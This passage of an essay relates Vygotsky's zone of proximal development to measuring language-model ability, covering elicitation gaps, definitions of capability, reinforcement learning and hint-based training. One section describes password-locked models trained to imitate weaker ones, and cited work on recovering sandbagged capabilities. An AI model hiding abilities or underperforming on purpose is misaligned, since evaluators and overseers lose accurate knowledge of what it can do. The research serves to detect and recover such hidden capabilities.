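Valsiner and van der Veer's other objection concerns novelty. If a child does alone tomorrow what she does with help today, a function has only moved from the pair to the child, which they call "mere transposition", and nothing new has developed. That is hard to reconcile with Vygotsky's general view that development produces new forms out of old ones. But if the function changes as the child takes it over, the examiner has not seen in the aided test what the child will end up with. Vygotsky apparently cannot hold both that the test predicts development and that development produces something new.

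This is a better argument than the paradox, although it treats prediction as all or nothing. An examiner might correctly predict that a girl will soon count pairs in an orderly way without knowing whether she will use a list, a diagram or a rule of her own. A way of thinking can also be new to a child even if other people already use it. When the girl starts asking herself which person to begin with, she has taken the question from her teacher, but she now asks it without being directed, which is a real change in how she thinks.

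Valsiner and van der Veer themselves supply some evidence for the defence. They trace Vygotsky's idea of imitation to the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin, for whom a child who imitates persistently also experiments with the model and alters it. If this kind of imitation drives development, the zone allowed for novelty from the start. Vygotsky never explained how an examiner should allow for that novelty, however, so that part of their charge remains.

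### A scale of help from 0 to 12

Poehner and Lantolf reply to both charges in *The ZPD, Second Language Learning, and the Transposition ~ Transformation Dialectic*. They argue mainly that development can be seen in the kind of help a person needs as well as in what she does alone. Someone who used to need the full answer and now needs only a hint has developed, even if she still fails without the hint. An observer can see that change as it happens.

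Their evidence comes from Aljaafreh and Lantolf (1994), in *Negative Feedback as Regulation and Second Language Learning*, who followed three women through an eight-week English course at the University of Delaware. Each wrote an essay a week and went over it with a tutor, who began with the vaguest help and became more explicit only as needed. Afterwards the researchers arranged the tutor's moves on a scale from 0 to 12. These are the main steps:

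| Point on the scale | What the tutor does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Asks the learner to find and correct errors alone before the session |
| 1 | Sits down with her, ready to discuss the essay |
| 3 | Says that something may be wrong in a sentence |
| 6 | Names the kind of error, such as tense |
| 7 | Identifies the error |
| 10 | Gives the correct form |
| 12 | Gives further examples of correct use |

The scale shows differences that an unaided test would miss. Two of the women left out "the" before "USA". One added it as soon as the tutor suggested that something else in the sentence was wrong. The other needed him to say that the problem was an article, remind her what the articles were and ask which one went with "USA". Even point 1 on the scale had an effect. N, a Spanish speaker, had read an essay twice without finding any errors, but when she went through it with the tutor, she changed "of"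 to "about" before he had said anything about it.

Aljaafreh and Lantolf also sorted the learners' responses into five levels. At level 1 a learner can neither notice nor correct an error, even with help, and at level 5 a learner makes few mistakes and corrects them without help. Poehner and Lantolf report that N averaged 2.6 for tenses and 4.3 for articles. An ordinary test would have shown only that N had trouble with both. Poehner and Lantolf predict that she will use articles correctly on her own well before tenses, and they say her teachers should plan for longer and more explicit work on tenses.

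This improves on Vygotsky's years of mental age because it specifies what help the learner had and replaces a vague promise about future development with a prediction that could prove wrong. But N's need for help is a fact about the present, as Valsiner and van der Veer would point out, and only her later essays could show whether she got articles right first, as predicted. Poehner and Lantolf leave that check to future research.

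N's scores for tenses also give some reason for caution. In the third week, one tense error took fourteen moves and the tutor still had to resolve it (level 1), but N corrected another as soon as the two of them sat down together (level 4). In the fourth week she was back at level 1. An average of 2.6 describes none of these occasions, and "tense" may well cover several abilities that develop separately. Lantolf and Aljaafreh, in *Second language learning in the zone of proximal development*, themselves found that learners slip back in the language they produce and can also need more help than they did the week before.

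The scale does not decide between the two readings either. Aljaafreh and Lantolf write that the tutor tries to "discover" the learner's zone, and also that tutor and learner construct it together. The choice of verb hardly matters in most tutorials, but it does at level 1. In the 1994 article, a tutor whose help gets no response is beginning to build the zone with the learner. In the 2021 article, the same lack of response means the feature lies outside the learner's zone. A tutor has a reason to continue under the first description, but could easily take the second as a reason to stop.

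#### Creative Spanish

Poehner and Lantolf answer the charge about novelty with an example from a university Spanish class taught by Yáñez-Prieto. Spanish has two simple past forms, the preterite, which presents an event as complete, and the imperfect, which presents it as ongoing. Yáñez-Prieto explained the idea behind the two forms and then had the students read a story by Julio Cortázar, who uses them in unexpected ways for effect. A student called Emma in the study then wrote about the evening she learned that her mother was seriously ill. She described the silent family dinner in the imperfect, where a reader would expect the preterite, because she wanted the reader to feel present in the room. She switched to the preterite for her walk downstairs to her mother's bedroom, to present each action as complete.

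Emma was doing more than following a rule. Poehner and Lantolf conclude that people must learn to reproduce a form before they can play with it, and they suggest dividing the zone into a reproductive part and a creative part. They acknowledge that this goes beyond what Vygotsky said about the zone.

A sceptic could answer that Cortázar had shown Emma the trick, so she transferred that as well. More seriously, nobody predicted her story from the help she had needed earlier. Poehner and Lantolf admit that they don't yet know how an assessment could take account of both parts. In effect they have accepted the choice Valsiner and van der Veer offered, assigning prediction to the reproductive part of the zone and novelty to the creative part.

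### Four learners

Vygotsky's own examples show where the readings give different verdicts.

| Learner | What a test finds | Assessment reading | Instructional reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice shown how to play chess | Fails alone and after the demonstration | No zone at present | No zone at present, but lessons might create one |
| Pupil stuck on an arithmetic problem | Fails alone, succeeds when someone starts the solution | A zone, if the gap is enough | A zone only if the help begins a new way of thinking |
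| Child learning to write | Does more with a teacher than alone | A zone that help reveals | A zone that lessons create |
| Adult learning to type | Does better with a coach than alone | A zone, if the gap is enough | No zone |

The two readings disagree most clearly about the typist. The assessment reading is weaker here, since it implies a zone where Vygotsky saw only the use of finished functions. A tester can agree with him by counting only maturing functions, but then the gap alone no longer shows that there is a zone, and the tester needs other evidence that a function is maturing. The stuck pupil raises the same question in a milder form, because his test result would be the same whether he had merely misread the problem or had never before thought of breaking a problem into parts. He can have a zone on both readings in the second case, whereas in the first nothing was developing and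 he should have no zone on either.

With the chess novice, the readings agree about today and differ about what to do next. A tester who finds no gap has a reason to offer the novice an easier game. A teacher who believes that lessons create zones will explain how the pieces move and try the demonstration again in a month. The tester has no reason to object to that plan, since nothing in the assessment reading rules out a zone that appears later. The mistake would be to treat "no zone at present" as a permanent fact about the person. (Chaiklin would add that chess lessons may never create a zone in his sense, because a child can reach the next age period without them.)

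The child learning to write is the hardest case, because the child has a zone on both readings, which differ only about its origin. Suppose two six-year-olds can write a little alone and more with help, and score the same on both aided and unaided tests. One starts lessons now and the other waits two years. If the deliberate control of language that writing requires was maturing anyway, the second child should have made much of the same progress in it by eight. If the lessons create that control, the second child should have fallen behind in tasks that require it, including tasks that involve no writing. Either result is compatible with a moderate version of the assessment reading, which accepts that earlier teaching helped to form the zone. Only the view that the functions mature without teaching requires the first result.

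## Defining a language model's ability by the help it is given

Valsiner thought nobody could find the full extent of a child's zone, because a girl who has learned to read from her grandmother can't unlearn it and start again with her father. Researchers can avoid this problem with a language model by copying it exactly. They can give one copy a hint, retrain a second, leave a third alone, and then test all three on the same problems. The scores often differ widely, so evaluators have to decide which to report as the model's ability.

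### Why one score does not settle it

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and calculates how likely each word or piece of a word is to come next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same model can therefore fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next.

The wording of a prompt can also affect how well a model answers. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. An evaluator can also put a few solved problems in the prompt before the real one, or ask for the reasoning step by step. Evaluators call all such steps elicitation, and the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* adds giving the model tools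 such as a Python interpreter, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticize one another.

The most drastic step is fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples of the task. This changes its parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

These steps can matter more than the choice of model. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power would have. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, describes work by the evaluation group METR in which elicitation made much more difference on some tasks than switching model versions. The audit concludes that a claim about ability that omits the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

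### A definition with the help written in

One remedy is to state the help along with the score. Let *m* be a model, *t* a task with a rule for scoring it, and *E* the set of interventions that the evaluator permits. Write S(*m*, *t*, *e*) for the score the model gets on new problems when the evaluator uses intervention *e*. The model's elicitation-relative ability is then the highest score that any permitted intervention produces:

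A(*m*, *t*, *E*) = max S(*m*, *t*, *e*), taken over every *e* in *E*

The elicitation gap is that score minus the score on a bare prompt *b*, which only states the problem, or A(*m*, *t*, *E*) − S(*m*, *t*, *b*). The bare prompt always belongs to *E*, so the gap can't be negative. Allowing more kinds of help can raise a model's ability in this sense but never lower it.

In an invented example, a model solves 20% of a set of problems from a bare prompt, 45% when the prompt includes five worked examples, 70% after training on 100 examples and 90% after training on 100,000.

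| Most help permitted | Ability | Elicitation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 20% | 0 points |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 45% | 25 points |
| Training on 100 examples | 70% | 50 points |
| Training on 100,000 examples | 90% | 70 points |

All four rows are true of the same model, and the choice of *E* depends on whose use of the model the evaluator has in mind. A firm whose staff will type questions into a website should probably look at the second row. A government worried about criminals who can download a model and retrain it needs the third or fourth. UK AISI similarly notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power.

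The choice can also change which of two models is better. Suppose a second model solves 30% of the problems from a bare prompt and 40% with five worked examples. It scores higher than the first model on the bare prompt but lower when both are given the examples.

This definition fixes one fault in Vygotsky's definition, which never specified how much help the examiner should give. But an evaluator can't observe the maximum, because there are more possible prompts than anyone could try. The best score found so far is an estimate of a lower bound, and someone may later find a better prompt.

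Picking the best result also selects for luck. If 20 prompts each give the model a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, each prompt's score on a 100-question test will typically fall about five points above or below 50%. The best of the 20 scores will average about 59% if these deviations are independent, even though the prompts are equally good.

The solution is to choose the prompt on one set of problems and report the score on another. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using a handful of problems for first experiments, 70 to 80% for tuning and the other 20 to 30% for the final test. It also asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded, the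 number of attempts, the reasoning effort and whether the model's safeguards were on.

NAAIMES describes elicitation as "unlocking or enhancing" a model's abilities. Like the definition above, this leaves open whether the help uncovers an ability or adds one. That is fine for someone who only wants to know what users could get out of a model, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to know what the model itself can do.

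### Harding and Sharadin on having a capability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) try to answer that second question. They begin with what they take to be the usual view among AI researchers, that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions. In the notation above, *E* would include every possible prompt and setting, and the model would have the ability if its highest score cleared a pass mark.

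They think this view is too generous. Suppose a prompt reads "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57. The answer is correct, but the model repeated a number instead of adding. A model that had memorized the test questions would also score well without the ability the test is meant to measure.

On their own account, a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". Trying in this sense doesn't require a mind. The model tries to add when adding best explains its output. To test whether the model is trying, an evaluator changes the input. Changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but changing "what is" to "what is the sum of" should not. The prompt about 57 fails the first check because the answer stays at 57 whatever the numbers are. The evaluator excludes such cases and counts successes among the rest.

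The condition also distinguishes between kinds of help. Worked examples, they suggest, mostly get the model to try the intended task instead of another. Asking for step-by-step reasoning makes success more likely once it is trying. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly leaves the ability in place but makes the model try less often.

Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself supply the capability. If the task is translating French words, for example, a reasonable prompt can tell the model to act as a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary.

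Harding and Sharadin's test may not exclude the dictionary. If the evaluator changes *chien* to *chat*, a model that looks words up will change its answer from "dog" to "cat", and if the evaluator rephrases the question, its answer will stay the same, so it passes both checks. The evaluator could detect its reliance on the dictionary by altering the dictionary so that *chien* means "table". A model that already knew French might still answer "dog", but one that depended on the dictionary would answer "table". However, this check would also count against a model that learns a new task from worked examples, since altering the examples would change its answers. The result therefore depends on which parts of the prompt the evaluator is willing to alter.

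Harding and Sharadin are stricter about training. They identify a model by its parameters and design, so they count a fine-tuned model as a different model. In the invented example, the original model's best score would be 45%, and the 70% and 90% scores would belong to its successors. They add that if a little training is enough to produce an ability, that is indirect evidence that the original model had it, and they suggest measuring how hard the ability was to elicit by the computing power required.

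They would judge "a little" by comparison with the original training, which for a modern model covers trillions of words. If each of the 100,000 examples is 500 words long, the total is 50 million words, a tiny fraction of that. By this standard, even the last row of the table might count as evidence of an ability the model already had, although most people would say it had learned something from 100,000 examples.

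### Worked examples with the wrong answers

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) had already tried altering the help in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. They wanted to know whether worked examples in a prompt tell a model which familiar task to do or teach it a new one. They used 16 sets of classification problems, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, and tested models from three families (GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT) in three conditions.

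In the first, the examples had correct labels. In the second, the labels were random, so a glowing review might be labeled "negative". Such examples can show the model what kind of task this is, but not which answers are right. In the third, the researchers replaced the labels with arbitrary characters, such as numbers, and gave no instructions. The model had to work out from the examples that, say, 1 went with good reviews and 0 with bad ones. The researchers randomly changed which character stood for which label between tests, so the model could not have learned the pairing in training.

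Random labels still helped, and with eight such examples the smallest GPT-3 model scored about ten points above chance. But larger models did little better than small ones, and extra examples added little. When the labels were arbitrary characters, small models gained almost nothing from additional examples, while large ones improved steadily. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well as with ordinary labels.

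The models are long out of date, but the design is still a good way to separate what a model learned before from what it learns from the prompt. A model that does better than chance with random labels must be relying on earlier learning, while one that succeeds with labels in a new code must have learned at least the code from the prompt.

The model learns little that is new, though, because to learn to write 1 for a good review it must already be able to tell good reviews from bad ones. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call task learning may be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model connects the pattern in the examples to concepts it already has. The results on a harder task are consistent with this. When the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scores with arbitrary labels rose less with model size and extra examples than they did for film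 reviews and similar material.

*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two processes also compete during training, and that stronger competition was associated with worse use of examples.

### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

The same question is more pressing with fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the model. If a model improves after training on 100 examples, an observer usually has no independent way to know whether it already had the ability.

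Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by testing models whose abilities they had hidden. They trained capable models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. A tester without the password would see a poor model, but the researchers knew how well it could perform. They then fine-tuned the models without using the password to see how much of the hidden performance came back.

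For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the locked ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because one letter carries much less information than a full solution. Training on one group of problems usually restored performance on others, sometimes even when the researchers had locked those with a different password. This is strong evidence that the training uncovered abilities the model already had, since a demonstration about one subject can hardly have taught it another.

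One could object that good demonstrations would improve any model. The experiment provides some evidence against this, because the researchers made their weak models for programming and mathematics by training small models on the strong model's solutions, and the small models stayed weak. But they were much smaller than the locked models, so a model of the same size that had never had the ability would be a better comparison.

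Fine-tuning on a few good examples has since become the standard way to recover hidden abilities, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) instead reset part of the internal activity of eleven locked models and recovered 94 to 101% of the hidden performance.

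Greenblatt and colleagues also found that help sometimes failed. When they had no good demonstrations and could only tell the model which of its own answers were right, the result depended on how good the answers it gave at the start were. In mathematics, a model imitating a very weak one seldom produced a correct solution, so the training had little to reinforce and recovered much less of the model's ability. The model had the ability throughout, so an evaluator would have been wrong to treat the failure as proof that it didn't.

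These results give some support to treating the 70% in the invented example as something the model could nearly do already, since 100 examples is within the range that recovered hidden abilities. They don't establish a cut-off, because a model might learn a small new skill from 100 examples or need more than 100 to recover an old one. In a test with very small models, abilities that the researchers had locked from the beginning of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as those they had locked afterwards. A password is also a simple way to hide an ability, and one that is hidden for some other reason may be harder to recover.

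### Whether reinforcement learning extends a model's reach

In the reinforcement learning used for mathematics and programming, the model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to show the model a correct solution. This method has greatly improved models' scores, but it may not add any new ability if it can only strengthen attempts that the model already makes occasionally.

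Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They compared base models, trained only to predict text, with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning, though the starting models for programming and visual problems had already had some further training. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 1%, that chance is 1% with one attempt and about 92% with 256.

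The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models they were trained from overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points after 128 attempts. In another experiment, the score on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the score on 256 attempts fell.

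Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. In an invented example, a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on one attempt has risen from 5% to 45%, but with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both and the trained model only the first.

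Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems. They checked 25 such problems from a test of school mathematics, and for 24 of them the model had written at least one solution with valid reasoning. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have produced them itself.

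Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model better at finding solutions already within its reach. Training on solutions written by a stronger model, however, raised the scores at every number of attempts they tried, so in that case the teacher seems to have supplied something new.

Whether the base model "could" already solve these problems depends on what *E* includes. The base model often has the greater ability if *E* includes 256 attempts and someone to pick out the right answer, but the trained model does if *E* allows only one attempt. The first condition is demanding, because 256 different answers to a mathematics problem are of little use to a student without an answer key. Harding and Sharadin, who require reliable success, would hesitate to credit a model with an ability it shows once in 256 tries. Yue and colleagues say they use the measure to find the limits of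 a model's reasoning, not to judge how useful the model is.

They also left open whether much longer training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) attributes most of the improvement to better formatting of answers, but finds that longer training also brought a modest improvement in reasoning. It examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The wrong answers came from a setting that always picks the likeliest next word. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29, which is not very surprising because it already solved them on 23.5% of single attempts.

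Other experiments give more reason to think that training can add something. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes work by Yuan and colleagues, who taught models individual functions, such as *f* and *g*, but withheld combinations such as *f*(*g*(*x*)). Reinforcement learning then helped the models learn the combinations and use the same skill in new settings. Whether that counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, but the models still had to learn to combine functions they already knew.

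The kind of feedback also matters. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) rewarded a base model for each correct step instead of only for the final answer, and the model's success rate rose above 90%. The model combined partial lines of reasoning into valid solutions that differed from the reference solutions. But a checker that approves each step gives the model much more information than one that marks only the final answer, so an evaluator should list step-by-step checking as a separate form of help in *E*.

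*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the dispute unresolved. There may be no single answer. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) show mathematically that a model given feedback only on its final answer can learn efficiently to chain steps together if getting an intermediate step right gives it a clear advantage in reaching the correct answer. Without that advantage, training may settle on a worse method. In some cases the advantage depends on the quality of the base model, so the same training on the same task can succeed with one model and fail with another.

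## Which reading an account of model ability can borrow

An evaluator might report that a model solves 20% of a set of problems from a bare prompt and 45% with five worked examples. This is roughly what Vygotsky's examiner did, comparing performance with and without a specified kind of help. Several machine-learning papers now use the term "zone of proximal development" for language models. Some use it to measure a model and others to train one, which roughly matches the division between the assessment and instructional readings.

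### Two scores and a named kind of help

The assessment reading is the natural one for an evaluator to borrow. It has always involved comparing a learner's scores with and without help, and testers after Vygotsky began to record the help as well. Guthke's five prompts and Aljaafreh and Lantolf's scale from 0 to 12 are effectively lists of permitted interventions.

Cui and Sachan (2025), in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, applied the idea to eight LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model questions with and without worked examples in the prompt. A question is in a model's zone if the model gets it wrong without the examples and right with them. Some questions were school mathematics problems, and the others required the model to say whether a text was for, against or neutral towards something.

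A question might look out of reach only because the examples were poor. Cui and Sachan therefore collected many candidate examples for each question and picked the ones that made the correct answer most probable. Examples chosen this way can give the answer away. This probably matters less in mathematics, where an example seldom reveals the answer to a different problem. But the questions about opinions have only three possible answers, and showing the model several examples labeled "against" easily makes "against" more probable. Part of the zone they measured on those questions could be the model repeating the label it had just seen.

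They found a similar pattern with a statistical model that predicts whether a language model will answer a question correctly when given examples, without using any information about the examples. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 for mathematics but only 0.66 for opinions. So success with help in mathematics depends to a fair extent on the language model and the question, which fits the assessment reading, while the choice of examples seems to matter more for opinions.

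Vygotsky thought that a child always does better with help than without it, but models sometimes do worse with help. When Cui and Sachan chose examples by their similarity to the question, a common method, the examples also turned right answers into wrong ones, on up to 14% of the mathematics questions and 18% of the others. An evaluator who takes the best score over all permitted interventions, including the bare prompt, will never see this loss, but a user with a single prompt may.

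They also found that two models typically shared most of the questions they could answer alone but fewer of the questions in their zones. For mathematics, the average overlap was 0.84 for questions answered alone and 0.58 for questions in the zones, where 1 means that the smaller set lies entirely inside the larger. Cui and Sachan correctly conclude that each model has its own zone, but this would be so even if the same questions were hard for all eight models, because a strong model answers alone what a weak one answers only with help. An eight-year-old and a twelve-year-old have different zones for the same reason.

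### What a model lacks

An account of model ability can easily borrow the two scores, but Vygotsky's explanation of them is harder to apply because it relied on age norms, on functions that are still maturing, and on a child who will keep growing after the test.

Vygotsky could say that one child's zone was four years and another's was one year because testers knew what children typically solve at each age. Percentage points are no substitute for years because they depend on which problems the evaluator includes in the test. Suppose a model scores 20% alone and 45% with help, and the evaluator then doubles the test by adding problems so easy that the model solves all of them alone. The scores become 60% and 72.5%, and the gap falls from 25 points to 12.5, although the model is the same.

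Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up*, offer a possible substitute for age. They order models from weakest to strongest and look for problems that every model below some point fails and every model from that point on solves. One of their series consists of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For a problem at the level of the 7-billion-parameter model, the two smaller models fail and the other three solve it. If the smallest model could solve such problems with worked examples, an evaluator could say that its zone was two levels wide.

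This is probably as close to mental age as anyone will get, but the levels depend on which models are in the series. The method also discards every problem that a weaker model solves and a stronger one misses. Inamdar and colleagues build one of their series from a single model by giving it between 0 and 16 worked examples, and its accuracy rises from 35% to 73%. Because the help defines the levels in that series, the series can't be used to measure how far help takes a model beyond its own level.

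Maturing functions are harder to match in a model. A child's memory and reasoning keep developing between tests, even on days without teaching, whereas a finished model's parameters stay fixed until someone changes them. The model's abilities formed during training, and a developer who saved copies along the way can trace how they formed, but most evaluators have only the finished model. Cui and Sachan accept that their method suits a model's current zone better than its development.

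Chaiklin's objection to loose uses of the zone also applies here, because an evaluator who finds a 25-point gap has no theory of which function the help develops or what that function leads to. The gap is still worth reporting, but calling it a "zone of proximal development" instead of an "elicitation gap" only adds the suggestion that something is developing.

Wallis (2026), in *LLMs and the ZPD*, proposes a theory of development for language models. Wallis argues that a model completing text is doing what Vygotsky's circle called primitive thinking, which means continuing a familiar practice without representing the things involved. For example, the older model GPT-3.5 can play decent chess by continuing the written record of a game, perhaps without keeping track of any piece. Someone would have to teach the model to think with symbols, which Wallis thinks happens through interaction. When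 a toddler says something like "duck", her grandfather takes it as a request and brings her to the pond, so she learns what the sound achieves well before she learns what it refers to.

This theory could meet Chaiklin's condition if it included a way to test whether a model has learned to think with symbols. Wallis's argument is conceptual and doesn't include such a test. The chess example can't be used as one, because a model that continues the record of a game might also be keeping track of the pieces.

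That leaves Vygotsky's forecast that a child will do alone tomorrow what he does with help today, provided the circumstances of his development stay the same. If a finished model's circumstances stay the same, it will do tomorrow exactly what it does today, and without the worked examples it goes back to 20%.

The forecast makes more sense for a model that someone will train further. Problems that the model solves with examples should be easier for it to learn than problems it fails either way. Vygotsky never reported this comparison for children, but Cui and Sachan made it for a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model on the mathematics problems and recorded the probability it assigned to the correct answers during training. That probability was higher for problems in the model's zone than for problems it had failed even with examples, but lower than for problems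 it had solved alone.

The result follows partly from the method. Cui and Sachan counted a problem as in the zone if they could find examples that made its correct answer probable, and many of those answers were probably not very unlikely without the examples. Inamdar and colleagues provide some further support. They trained a model on problems it had solved only with worked examples, starting with those that needed the fewest, and this turned a temporary gain into a lasting one.

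### Training with hints

Since a model improves only when someone trains it, the instructional reading ought to describe training well, and it does. Reinforcement learning makes a model's better attempts at a problem more likely, so if all the attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the problem. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScaffold*, give the chance that a group of *G* attempts contains both successes and failures as

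u(*p*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*G* − *p*^*G*

where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With eight attempts and a *p* of 1%, the chance of a useful group is about 8%. A hint that raises *p* to 50% raises it to over 99%. Help thus lets the model learn from a problem that would otherwise have taught it almost nothing, which is close to what Vygotsky claimed for teaching.

*Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method built around such hints. The model gets no hints for the first 15% of training, so that it isn't helped with problems it would soon have solved anyway. After that, whenever every attempt at a problem fails, the method adds a hint to the prompt. The hints first name a concept or formula, then outline a plan and finally give a calculation step, stopping as soon as the model succeeds. This is much like Guthke's series of prompts, except that the hints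 are used for teaching instead of testing.

A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained this way and then tested without hints, scored 43.3% on a 2024 mathematics competition. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it scored 30.0%. The competition has only 30 questions, so the difference is four answers, but the average over seven tests also rose, from 45.2% to 50.9%. Zhang, Wu and colleagues also counted how often a problem went from solvable with a hint to solvable without one. This happened 2,670 times for a smaller model, while ordinary training produced 1,123 changes from failure to success. For the larger model, the counts were much closer, at 483 and 434.

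Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, give a different kind of help when a small model gets a question right less than half the time. They show it the question again with a correct solution from a larger model and one of its own wrong solutions, without labeling which is correct. Another prompt lists the small model's wrong answers and labels them as wrong.

They tracked questions that a model with 2 billion parameters had failed at every attempt. After this training, it answered 28% of them correctly at least half the time without help. When they repeated hard questions but gave no help, the figure was 4%. The help clearly made a large difference to what the model learned, though a run of failures doesn't prove that it could never have solved a question alone, as Yue and colleagues showed by allowing hundreds of attempts.

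In AutoScaffold, a stronger model regularly reviews the student model's attempts, identifies what is going wrong and rewrites the advice in the training prompts. Zhang, Hu and colleagues then test the student without the advice. It did better than with ordinary reinforcement learning in all four kinds of task, for example by 7.2 percentage points on household chores in a simulated home. A fixed list of skills from an earlier project left the student 8.1 points below ordinary training. Adjusting the help seems to have mattered a good deal here, unlike in the replication with three-year-olds, though the content of the advice also differed.

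All three methods fit the instructional reading, because success with help counts only as a step towards success without it. They still need an unaided test to find the problems a model needs help with, so they also use a little of the assessment reading. *AgentFrontier* (2025), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, uses both readings explicitly. It defines the zone as tasks that a model can't solve alone but can master with guidance, and turns such tasks into training material and an exam.

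Other papers mean much less by the term. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025), the zone is language slightly harder than the learner can already manage, so a teacher model produces English of rising difficulty on the European scale for language learners. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the zone to a weight, *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest for problems that the model solves half the time. This formula includes no helper, so it isn't the zone on either reading. A rival method that gives more weight to hard problems did better on mazes and school mathematics. This result is evidence against favouring problems of middling difficulty, but not against Vygotsky, whose zone depends on what the learner can do with help.

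### Everything a model could learn

A good description of training is not necessarily a good account of what a model can do now. A model can learn many things from enough suitable examples, so if everything that teaching could bring into its zone counts towards its ability, a model that knows no Basque can translate Basque. If the zone counts only after teaching, the untaught model has no zone, and the evaluator can't say what a user might get it to do with a week's work.

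An evaluator could answer this objection by setting a limit, such as 100 examples and an hour of computing, and crediting the model only with what it achieves within that limit. That would exclude Basque. This works only because the limit is a set of permitted interventions, which the definition of elicitation-relative ability already includes, so the instructional reading contributes nothing.

A limit on examples also doesn't separate help that uncovers an ability from help that adds one, and neither does the type of training. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point may only make existing behaviour more frequent.

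*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) suggests a better kind of limit, which counts information instead of examples. Roughly, this means adding up how surprising each training answer is to the model just before it trains on that answer, then subtracting the surprise that remains after training. If every answer is one of four letters, each is worth 2 bits to a model that is guessing. A model that already had the knowledge and only had to learn to answer properly might take in only 10 bits, from its first five answers. A model that had to learn the meanings of 1,000 words would take in about 2,000 bits.

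Measuring teaching in bits is an improvement, because a long training run no longer counts as a lot of teaching if the model had nothing left to learn after the first few examples. But somebody still has to decide how many bits make a new ability, since a few bits may be enough to teach the model a short rule that lets it do something it could not do before.

### Six kinds of help

We can test both readings on the invented model by giving it two more kinds of help. Suppose it solves 60% of the problems when the prompt contains the first half of each solution, and 80% when it can write and run Python programs.

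| Help | Score | Assessment reading | Instructional reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 20% | The model's actual level | What earlier training produced |
| Five worked examples | 45% | A zone of 25 points | No lasting zone |
| Training on 100 examples | 70% | Probably an ability the model nearly had | Teaching, but perhaps of nothing new |
| Training on 100,000 examples | 90% | Doubtful as a fact about the original model | Probably a new ability |
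| First half of the solution | 60% | The model can finish, but perhaps not begin | A zone only if the model later needs less help |
| Python | 80% | A score for the model and the tool together | No zone while the model stays the same |

The readings first differ on the worked examples. A nine-year-old who has used a hint may remember it next week, whereas the model's parameters are the same after the conversation as before. Pan and colleagues showed that a large model can learn a new set of labels from its prompt, so the examples may teach it something, but it keeps what it learned only while the examples remain in the prompt.

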